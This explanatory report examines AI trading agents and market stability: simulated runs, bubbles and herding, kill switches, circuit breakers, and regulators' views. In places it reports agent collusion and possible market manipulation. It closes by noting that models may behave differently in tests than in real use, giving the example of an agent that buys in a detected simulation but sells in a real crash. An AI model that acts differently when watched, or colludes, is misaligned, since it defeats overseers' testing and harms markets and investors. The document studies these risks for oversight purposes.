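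Anand and colleagues gave the same decision to DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy with the same instructions. The risk of default had almost no effect on these agents, because they compared average payoffs instead of learning from losses. When either redeeming or staying was clearly better, they all chose it.

In the middle range, where the best choice depends on what the other investors do, the copies disagreed. They worked out the payoffs almost correctly. At θ = 0.55, their average estimate was that redeeming became better once 13.6 others had redeemed, and the correct figure was 13.3. But some stayed because they predicted that everyone would choose what was best for the group. Others redeemed because they treated each choice as equally likely, prepared for the worst, or predicted that everyone would play safe.

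The researchers had set the model to minimise randomness, so there were only tiny numerical differences between copies. When several lines of reasoning were about equally good, those differences were enough to change the decision. The result was a partial run whose size would be hard to predict.

When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ, they all concluded that an investor should redeem if its estimate fell below some cut-off, and they expected the others to reason the same way. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. With these private estimates, total redemptions closely matched what economic theory predicts.

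The wording of the instructions also affected the agents' choices. Fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of a fund and called the options Action A and Action B. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes language models more cautious about money. If so, a firm could unknowingly make its agent more likely to join a run by rewording a prompt.

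The fund study tested one model in one game, which is too little to support the conclusion drawn from it in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab Q&A (2025) that language models are the safer choice if the main goal is financial stability. The study's instructions fully described the payoffs, and each agent made a single decision without seeing prices move. Language models have done much worse in simulated markets where they see past prices and trade repeatedly.

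### Language models and bubbles

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) adapted a market that economists have used since the 1980s to study bubbles among human traders. Each of 20 language-model agents starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 20 rounds, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share is worth 14. The agents know the odds, and the experimenters buy back every share at a fixed price at the end, so the agents have no good reason to think that the value is changing.

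Averaged over 14 models, the price still rose well above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. Ouyang and Sui report the average squared difference between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of that figure for seven models, as a rough guide to the typical error in markets where all 20 agents used the same model.

| Model | Typical error in a price that should be 14 |
|---|---|
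| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

The newer Llama and Gemini models did far better than the older ones. A vendor's update could therefore make a stable agent unstable, or the reverse, and a firm that had tested only the earlier version would not know. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the table doesn't show how the latest models would trade.

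Bubbles formed because agents treated past price rises as evidence of future ones. After a 10% rise in the previous round, an agent's return forecast was about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current round and about six points higher over ten rounds. Once the price was above the fixed value of 14, a further rise should have lowered the forecast instead. The agents bought because of these forecasts, and their buying raised the price again, which seemed to confirm the forecasts.

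People also extrapolate from recent prices, but earlier research found that human investors often trade surprisingly little on their own forecasts. The language-model agents traded on theirs much more strongly. Ouyang and Sui suggest this is because an agent writes its forecast just before its order, so the forecast influences what it writes next. Human investors' reluctance to act on their forecasts may sometimes protect the market when those forecasts are bad.

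The agents had another human habit, but this one should have slowed the bubbles. They tended to sell shares that had risen above the price they paid, even after the researchers accounted for the agents' forecasts. Selling after a rise works against the rise, but it wasn't enough in the worst markets.

Many agents also identified the price as too high. During bubbles, their written plans more often described a share as overvalued but worth holding until they could sell it. An agent that can explain why a price is wrong may still help push it further in the same direction. A supervisor who reads its reasoning would therefore have to check what the agent plans to do about the error.

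Ouyang and Sui then tested whether instructions could change this behaviour. Bubbles grew when prompts encouraged agents to follow price trends and sell to later buyers, and shrank when prompts told them to give less weight to recent prices and more to dividends and the share's constant value. This is good evidence that prompts can affect stability in either direction, but the size of the effect is unclear. Ouyang and Sui score the agents' reasoning from zero to one, yet they report changes of more than five. They also interpret a lower score on one measure as more extrapolation in one place and less in another.

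Prompts of this kind would also be harder to write for a real share. In the experiment, everyone could work out that the correct price was 14, but an agent told to trade on a real company's true value would have to estimate it. Many agents using the same model might make the same mistake.

### Agents that steady prices

Gufler and colleagues found that learning agents can help absorb temporary selling. Their agents use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network and lets them take positions of any size. Each agent repeatedly divides its money between one share and a safe asset. The simulated prices draw on data from ten US shares and respond to facts about each company and to changes in investors' demand that nobody can observe directly.

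Those changes in demand tend to fade. If investors temporarily lose interest in a share, its price drops too low for the company's profits and other characteristics, then partly recovers. The agents learned to recognise and buy these underpriced shares without being told this. Prices then fell less when other investors sold. They also became harder to predict from public information, which is a sign of an efficient market.

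The improvement was smaller than fully informed traders would have achieved, and the shortfall grew as more agents took part. Gufler and colleagues attribute this to the random trades that agents make while exploring. For example, one agent may make a large experimental purchase just after another has bought the same share. The price rises, and the earlier buyer mistakenly treats its own strategy as successful. When many agents learn at once, it is harder for each to separate the results of its own decisions from the effects of the others' experiments.

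A firm that trains its agent alone on past data would not see this problem, so the agent could perform better in testing than in a market full of similar agents. The experiment's design also favoured steadier prices in two ways. It prevented collusion by hiding anything that depended on earlier trades, and it made price errors tend to reverse. An agent trained to expect a recovery would lose money on lasting falls like those in the Paris study.

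Language models can also be less prone than people to follow a crowd, as Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve found in 2025 in an information-cascade experiment. In a cascade, traders decide one after another, each with a private clue and a view of what earlier traders chose. Suppose the first two buy. The third, whose clue points to selling, decides that the others must know better and buys as well. Everyone after that may do the same, so a long run of purchases can rest on only two clues. An agent that acts on its own clue ends the run and adds new information to the market.

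Similarly, Ouyang and Sui report that Henning and colleagues found that language models traded more rationally than people in controlled markets. This is compatible with the bubbles, because people also form bubbles in this kind of market, so a language model could do better than the average human trader and still make a price unstable.

### Why the results differ

The table compares what the agents in each experiment responded to and how they could make money.

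| Experiment | Agents responded to | What paid | Effect on price or fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding speculators (Dou and colleagues) | The last price and asset value | Holding back together | Smaller but less accurate price moves |
| Planning speculators (Goldstein) | Expected effects of their own trades | Selling to momentum traders | Amplified |
| Q-learning fund investors (Anand and colleagues) | Their own past payoffs | Staying, if others stayed | Unnecessary runs |
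| Language-model fund investors (Anand and colleagues) | A description of the payoffs | Matching the others in the middle range | Partial runs of uncertain size |
| Language-model traders (Ouyang and Sui) | Price history and dividends | Buying low, or selling to a later buyer | Large bubbles with some models, almost none with others |
| Deep-learning traders (Gufler and colleagues) | Signs of temporary demand | Trading against price errors | Steadied, but less than was possible |

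Agents steadied prices when they could profit from correcting an error and had information that helped them recognise it. They did harm when they took the price itself as a reason to buy, or when they could profit from other traders' mistakes. Language models did both, so knowing the kind of AI is not enough to predict what an agent will do. The kind of AI still matters, because in the fund experiment Q-learning and language-model agents behaved very differently in the same game.

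Two results seem to conflict on how dangerous it is for many firms to use one model. Copies of DeepSeek R1 acting as fund investors split between redeeming and staying, but Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek-based traders sold together and deepened the simulated crash. One possible explanation is that the fund investors faced a close decision, while the traders consistently tended to sell. Wang and Saxena also built that tendency into every agent instead of querying the model each time. Copies of a model are most likely to act together when its training strongly favors one answer, which may be the case in a sharp market fall.

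Shared mistakes add up much faster than independent ones. Suppose 100 firms each trade 1,000 shares by mistake, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If their mistakes are independent, the net order will typically be around 10,000 shares, because many purchases and sales cancel out. If all 100 firms use a model that makes the same mistake, the net order will be 100,000 shares. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which risk to the financial system rises with the use of AI, with how closely the algorithms' signals match, and with how strongly their predictions affect prices.

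Mixing different models in a market reduces bubbles only some of the time. Ouyang and Sui ran markets with 12 agents from each of two models. Adding DeepSeek V3 to a market of GPT-4o mini agents made the bubble much smaller, but some other pairs did about as badly as the worse model alone. Two models from different companies can extrapolate in the same way, since both learned from similar human writing. A regulator who counted only vendors could overestimate how varied the market's behaviour would be.

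### From rounds to real time

Most of these experiments run in rounds, with every agent deciding before the price changes. They can show whether an agent would buy or sell, but not whether it could cancel an order in time. In Ouyang and Sui's market, a model that answered in one second would have had no advantage over one that took four minutes.

The length of a round also determines whether a person could help. If each of the 20 rounds represented a day, a supervisor would have weeks to study the bubble and change the agents' instructions, but if each represented ten seconds, the whole market would last three minutes and 20 seconds. The decisions and prices would be the same in both cases. None of the six experiments in the table includes a supervisor who notices the problem late and intervenes, so they cannot show how much damage a given oversight delay would allow. Wang and Saxena came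 closer by varying how often the agents made decisions, but they did not vary how quickly human supervisors responded.

Goldstein argues that results from AI agents should carry over to real markets better than results from human volunteers, because an algorithm does not know that it is in an experiment. Even so, a simulated market can differ from a real one. The agents in the fund played 500,000 rounds of a game whose rules never changed, whereas a trading firm can train its agents on only a few past crises. Most of the simulations also leave out human traders, who might have recognised a bubble or joined it. Ouyang and Sui add that commercial trading systems often use reinforcement learning or specially trained models instead of a general language model with a prompt.

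A more useful experiment would let agents trade continuously, cause a fault in one of them, and let a supervisor stop it after one second, one minute or ten minutes. Comparing the price falls would measure the effect of each delay. Repeating the test with several firms stopping their agents at once would show when the loss of buyers did more harm than the fault. Central banks could help design such tests. The Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank already have a joint project in this area, Project Logos.

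## Controls that act before a person can, and decisions left to people

Firms and exchanges already have several controls that can act before a supervisor notices a problem. The table lists the main ones in US share trading, roughly in the order they would take effect.

| Control | Trigger | Action | Restart | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit (microseconds) | An order is too large, badly priced, or would take the firm past a ceiling | Blocks the order | Immediate, for any order within the limit | The ceiling is too high, or nobody adds up several ceilings |
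| Kill switch (milliseconds if automatic, often minutes if a person decides) | A large loss, position or burst of orders, or a person's decision | Cancels open orders and stops new ones | An authorised person switches the program back on | The firm keeps a position it can't hedge |
| Price band for one share (immediate, with a pause after 15 seconds) | The price reaches a set distance from its recent average | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses the share | An auction after five minutes or more | Related prices lose their guide |
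| Market-wide halt (minutes or hours into a fall) | The S&P 500 is 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes, or for the day at 20% | Auctions, share by share | Investors sell early to avoid being stuck |

### Limits on orders and positions

The main US rule on pre-trade limits is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give their clients access to one. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must check that it is within preset credit and capital limits. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a client with fast software can't skip them to save time.

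The checks are simple arithmetic, but a firm has to count open orders as well as completed purchases. Suppose an agent may hold at most $10 million of a stock. It already holds $9 million and sends ten orders to buy another $1 million each. If none has been filled yet, a check that counts only completed purchases would allow all ten, and the agent could end up with $19 million. Counting open orders too would limit it to one. The firm also has to add up its positions across exchanges, because a separate $10 million limit on each of ten exchanges allows $100 million in total.

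Limits on order size would not have stopped Knight Capital's program, which sent millions of small orders. A limit on the total position could have stopped it, but no system enforced the $2 million limit on Knight's account.

A position limit also greatly reduces the potential loss from a slow human response. An agent that wrongly buys $1 million a second would reach a $10 million limit after ten seconds. If a supervisor took 45 minutes to step in, the standard deviation of the loss at 20% annual volatility would be about $43,000 with the limit and $6.7 million without it.

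A warning is a much weaker control than a block. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order to sell $444 billion. According to the UK regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but passed the other $189 billion to a trading algorithm. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 lines of warnings, only the first few of which were visible without scrolling. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. A block on any order above $1 billion would have stopped the entire order.

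### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a program from trading, but it doesn't sell what the program has already bought. Suppose a market maker buys $20 million of shares and normally then sells index futures of the same value, so that a fall in the whole market costs it little. A supervisor sees the unusual share orders and cuts off all the firm's programs before they have sold the futures. If the market falls 2% before someone can sell the futures by hand, the firm loses $400,000, even though the switch worked as intended.

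A more selective switch would block orders that add risk but allow those that reduce the firm's position. This works only if the software's record of the position is correct. If it shows the firm holding 100,000 shares when the firm actually owes 100,000, every sale that seems to reduce the position will make it larger. The switch should therefore calculate the position from a separate source, such as the exchange's reports of completed trades.

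Kill switches can also remove buyers when other investors most need them, as automatic stops did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares, and all of them switch off after a 3% fall. Offers to buy 10,000 shares disappear at once. If each firm instead halved its offer at 3% and withdrew at 6%, offers to buy 5,000 shares would remain after the first 3% fall. But the firms would lose more in a long fall, so few would choose this arrangement unless they had some other reason to.

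With a language-model agent, the switch should cut the connection to the exchange rather than send the agent an instruction to stop, because a control outside the agent works the same way however clever or confused the agent is. The agent might misread an instruction, or have access to a second brokerage account that the supervisor forgot about. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent incidents have further illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

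### Price bands and market-wide halts

Exchanges use price bands to limit sudden price moves, whatever their cause. For most large US companies, a share may trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies, and the bands for many shares are wider just before the close. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95. If the lowest selling offer stays at $95 for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on every exchange for at least five minutes, then holds an auction to set a new price.

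The 15 seconds give buyers a chance to appear, so one clumsy order doesn't interrupt trading for everyone. But the bands limit only the speed of a fall. A share that lost 0.5% every minute would fall by 26% in an hour without triggering a pause, because the five-minute average would follow it down. Most mini flash crashes would not trigger a pause either, since a move of 0.8% is well inside the band.

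Trading halts across the market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The first threshold was 10% during the 2010 Flash Crash, which reversed without reaching it. Regulators lowered the threshold to 7% afterwards.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March, it stopped trading almost as soon as the market opened, but selling continued after the halt and the index closed 12% down. The halt may have prevented a worse fall, since the index never reached the 13% threshold, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

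### When pauses cause trouble

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses in individual shares disrupted the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares or other assets that investors can trade like a single share. US share prices dropped sharply at the opening after steep falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Some funds that held large US companies briefly fell by more than 20%, although the S&P 500 fell by just over 5%.

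Market makers usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying the fund and selling the shares when the fund is too cheap, or doing the reverse when it is too expensive. Suppose a fund holds shares in ten companies, in equal amounts by value, and exchanges have paused trading in three of them. If each paused share could reopen anywhere between its last price and 20% below it, the fund might be worth up to 6% less than it seems, so a cautious market maker will offer 6% less for it. The market maker also can't sell the paused shares to protect itself, so it may offer even less or stop quoting.

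Like the pauses, the late opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange that morning contributed to the problem by leaving market makers without current prices. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen paused shares. The listing exchange can now extend the pause and gradually widen the range of prices it will accept in its reopening auction, and other exchanges wait for that auction before they resume trading. These changes make a share less likely to reopen at a poor price and immediately pause again.

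China's stock market raised a different concern in January 2016, that a threshold could prompt the selling it was meant to prevent. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January, it closed within half an hour of opening, after less than 15 minutes of trading. Officials suspended the rule that evening.

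A circuit breaker can make investors sell sooner as prices approach its threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. In a market that pauses trading when the index falls 5% and closes for the day at 7%, an investor who plans to sell in the afternoon may see the index down 4.5% and sell now, because a further small fall would prevent her from selling. Others do the same, and their selling takes the index to 5%. When trading resumes, everyone who still wants to sell knows that a further fall of two percentage points will close the market, so they also have a reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that price swings grow as a market nears its threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

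The Chinese case is suggestive evidence of the effect, but investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made the selling worse. In the US, the thresholds for the first and second halts are six percentage points apart, and in March 2020 the market never fell far enough to trigger the second. A learning agent could also pick up the habit of selling just before a halt, since that would often pay better than being stuck in one.

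### Slowing the market itself

Exchanges can also slow trading at all times. The US exchange IEX passes incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This speed bump protects certain resting orders whose prices IEX updates, without the delay, when prices change on other exchanges. It doesn't change which of two outside traders' orders arrives first, because both face the same delay.

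Some exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately. This gives market makers time to cancel a stale quote before anyone can trade against it, so they may quote narrower spreads. But they can also cancel when they suspect that a large order is coming, so the quotes an investor sees may be gone before her order arrives.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a larger change, frequent batch auctions, which would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. The paper found that price gaps between S&P 500 futures and SPY, a fund that follows the same index, typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011. The profit on a typical gap hardly changed over that period, even though traders were spending more to close the gaps sooner.

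In the earlier example of a stale quote, the first trader to arrive made $40 by buying 1,000 shares at $10.01 that were now worth $10.05. In a batch auction, everyone who sees the opportunity within the same tenth of a second has an equal chance to bid. Their competing bids push the price towards $10.05, leaving little profit for anyone. The market maker loses much less and also has time to cancel its quote.

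Speed would matter only at the end of each interval between auctions. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds, or 0.1% of the time. The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions a few seconds apart until 2020, so a large market can work this way. But an exchange might struggle to switch alone, because traders who want to sell immediately could go to its competitors.

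Speed bumps and batch auctions reduce the cost of races between machines, but they do not give a supervisor time to intervene. With an auction every tenth of a second, a person who needs 30 seconds to stop a program would miss 300 of them. Neither measure provides a buyer when every market maker has reached its limit.

### What the EU and the UK require

In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets detailed rules for firms that use trading algorithms. It has applied since January 2018, long before firms began trying out language-model agents, but EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to cover them. The definition includes any trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention.

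A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every exchange it uses. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Automatic checks must limit the price, value and quantity of orders and the number of messages the firm sends. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

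The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Each year, the firm must assess its own systems and controls, including a test at twice the highest message volume from the previous six months. Senior management must approve the resulting report.

Even when an alert arrives within five seconds, the supervisor needs more time to stop the agent. An agent that wrongly buys $1 million a second has bought $5 million when the alert arrives. If the supervisor stops it 30 seconds later, it has bought $35 million, and if she takes ten minutes, $605 million. The firm also has to decide in advance which events should trigger an alert. An agent that builds up a dangerous position through trades that all look normal may not trigger one.

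The UK carried these rules into its own law when it left the EU. British firms must also certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms, approve material changes to them or monitor them are fit to do so. Recent announcements have mostly explained how existing rules apply to AI. According to the National Law Review, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 and proposed no new rules. The FCA praised firms that kept human oversight meaningful rather than a formality. It also found that some had introduced AI tools before deciding who would be accountable for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems.

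The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500.

### A bad hour

Under these rules, software enforces the limits and people make most of the decisions around them. People choose the agent's goals and how much it may lose. They approve changes, since a new version of the agent may behave differently from the one they tested. They also decide when to restart it, because an automatic restart might repeat the fault. If something goes wrong, a regulator can fine the firm or ban a manager, but it can't hold a program to account.

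Here is how that might work for an agent that makes a market in one US company's shares. The company and all the numbers are invented.

| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent's news reader confuses the company with another of a similar name. The agent raises its estimate of the share's value from $100 to $103 and starts buying 1,000 shares a second. | The agent |
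| 10:00:05 | The monitoring system raises an alert. The agent has bought 5,000 shares. | Software |
| 10:00:50 | The agent reaches its limit of 50,000 shares, and the pre-trade check blocks further purchases. | Software |
| 10:02 | The supervisor uses the kill switch. The firm still holds $5 million of shares. | Supervisor |
| 10:05 | She sells $5 million of index futures by hand. | Supervisor |
| 10:12 | Bad economic news arrives. The share drops to $95, stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, and pauses. | The exchange's software |
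| 10:17 | The share reopens at $94. | The exchange's auction |
| 10:20 to 10:50 | A trader sells the shares gradually at an average of $95 and closes the futures position. An engineer finds the fault. | Trader and engineer |
| 11:00 | The head of trading restarts the agent with a fifth of its old limit and no news reader. | Head of trading |

The firm loses $250,000 on the shares. If the index falls 2%, the futures make $100,000, reducing the loss to about $150,000 before trading costs. The supervisor took nearly two minutes to respond to the alert, but the position didn't grow in that time because the limit had already stopped the buying. If she had been away from her desk until 10:10, the agent would still have held 50,000 shares. Without the limit, it would have held 600,000, worth about $60 million.

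Some decisions still required a person. At 10:02, the supervisor could have sold the shares for nearly $100 each and avoided most of the loss. She chose to hedge and find out more first, which would have been the better choice if a quick sale had pushed the price down and the news had been good. Ten minutes later, she could not sell because the exchange had paused trading.

The most important human mistake probably came before 10:00. Someone approved the news reader without testing it on companies with similar names, although the firm had days to do so. Deciding whether to restart will also be difficult, because the firm earns nothing from the agent while it is off, which gives the head of trading a reason to accept the first plausible explanation of the fault. A smaller limit lets him restart before he is certain of the cause, at a fifth of the previous risk.

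### Whether existing rules are enough

Several regulators now doubt that controls designed for individual firms will be enough if AI agents spread. Breeden said in June 2026 that it was unrealistic to rely on human approval for everything an agent does, and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She asked whether authorities could observe and contain the combined behaviour of many agents. She said simulations could help explore whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that by September Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

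A market-wide switch could stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Stopping all trading would resemble the US halts, which have no equivalent in the EU and the UK, where exchanges pause only individual shares and contracts. Stopping only AI agents would require a way to identify their orders. EU and UK firms already have to record which algorithm was responsible for a trade, but the record doesn't show whether that algorithm relies on the same language model as a competitor's. Firms would also argue over whether a fixed-rule program that takes its instructions from a language model counts as AI.

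Stopping only AI agents could also do harm. If agents had placed 60% of the buy orders for a share and 40% of the sell orders when the authorities used the switch, the remaining people and older programs would have only 40% of the original buy orders to absorb 60% of the original sell orders. The switch would be safest when agents provide little liquidity, but the market would also have the least need for the switch then.

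Adrian (2026), a senior official of the International Monetary Fund, warned in the speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that fast automated trading could spread to less liquid assets. Traders often buy and sell these over the counter, meaning directly with one another instead of through an exchange. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in these markets, which have no obvious place to halt all trading. An exchange can stop matching orders in a share, but if 30 dealers trade a bond by private message, stopping one of them leaves the other 29 free to trade.

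Adrian also pointed out that generative AI speeds up the writing and testing of trading strategies, which could put pressure on the slow human decisions that the current rules depend on. If a team that used to submit two new strategies a month starts submitting two a day, the person who approves them faces the same problem as someone who has to approve every order.

Officials disagree more about how likely the danger is than about what it would look like. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that Jonathan Hall, the Bank of England committee member who imagined the trading agent Flo, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that AI in financial markets did not yet pose a systemic risk. A year later, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify price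 swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. The warning was about what agents could do, so it is compatible with his earlier statement about the present.

In the US, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November 2026 that reliance on AI models could lead traders to act as a herd, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, CNA reported. In February 2025 he had similarly suggested that agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale* (2025). Another governor, Lisa Cook, also raised the danger of collusion and manipulation but said research put the likelihood low, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*. CNA reports that 87% of the Fed's contacts named AI as a salient risk in a Fed survey, but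 this is weak evidence of concern about herding or manipulation, because the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's financial stability committee judged that firms still made only limited use of AI agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee still wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority and independence. It also warned that agents could leave firms and regulators with less time to respond, and could cause trouble even when each one works as intended.

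The FCA thinks its existing powers are enough for now. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that the priority was to use those powers fully. A good argument for this view is that a pre-trade limit blocks an oversized order whether it came from a fixed rule, a language model or a human trader. AI-specific rules would also need to define AI, and firms could redesign their software to fall outside the definition. The bad hour described above involved a language model, but ordinary limits kept the loss small.

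In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

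Existing rules look adequate for one firm's faulty agent, provided the firm sets sensible limits and enforces them. They are much weaker when many firms make the same mistake. Suppose 100 firms each allow an agent to sell up to $10 million of the same stock, and all the agents sell the full amount because they use the same model. The market receives $1 billion of sell orders, but no firm has broken its limit and no supervisor sees anything alarming in her own agent's position. Price bands and trading halts would take effect only after the price had fallen.

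### Finding common behaviour before prices move

Ideally, a regulator would discover the 100 agents' similar behavior before they all sell, but their ordinary trades may not reveal it. Suppose every agent sells when a share falls by 3% within an hour, but their other trades depend on their clients' differing needs. On a calm day, their orders look unrelated. The shared rule becomes visible only after the price has fallen by 3% and the selling has begun.

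A more sensitive warning system would produce false alarms. If a regulator monitors 50 markets and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the regulator will receive about 125 false alarms in a year of 250 trading days. If dangerous herding occurs once every two years, only about one alarm in 250 will be real, even if the system never misses a case. No authority could halt a market on evidence that weak, though it could respond to an alarm by telephoning a few firms.

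Regulators can look for weaknesses that firms share before those weaknesses show up in trades. They could ask firms which models and versions they use, though two different models may still make the same mistake. Reports of near misses would also help. The firm in the bad hour lost only $150,000, which would attract little attention, but 20 other firms might use the same news reader. If the firm reported the error quickly, the others could fix the reader before it misread a headline about a much larger company.

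Regulators could also give many firms' agents the same simulated crash and compare their orders. If 80 out of 100 sold in the first minute, they would have reason to ask for lower limits or different designs while the real market was still calm. The Bank of England's current work on herding is a step in this direction. But Breeden noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that detected the simulation might buy throughout it but sell in a real crash.
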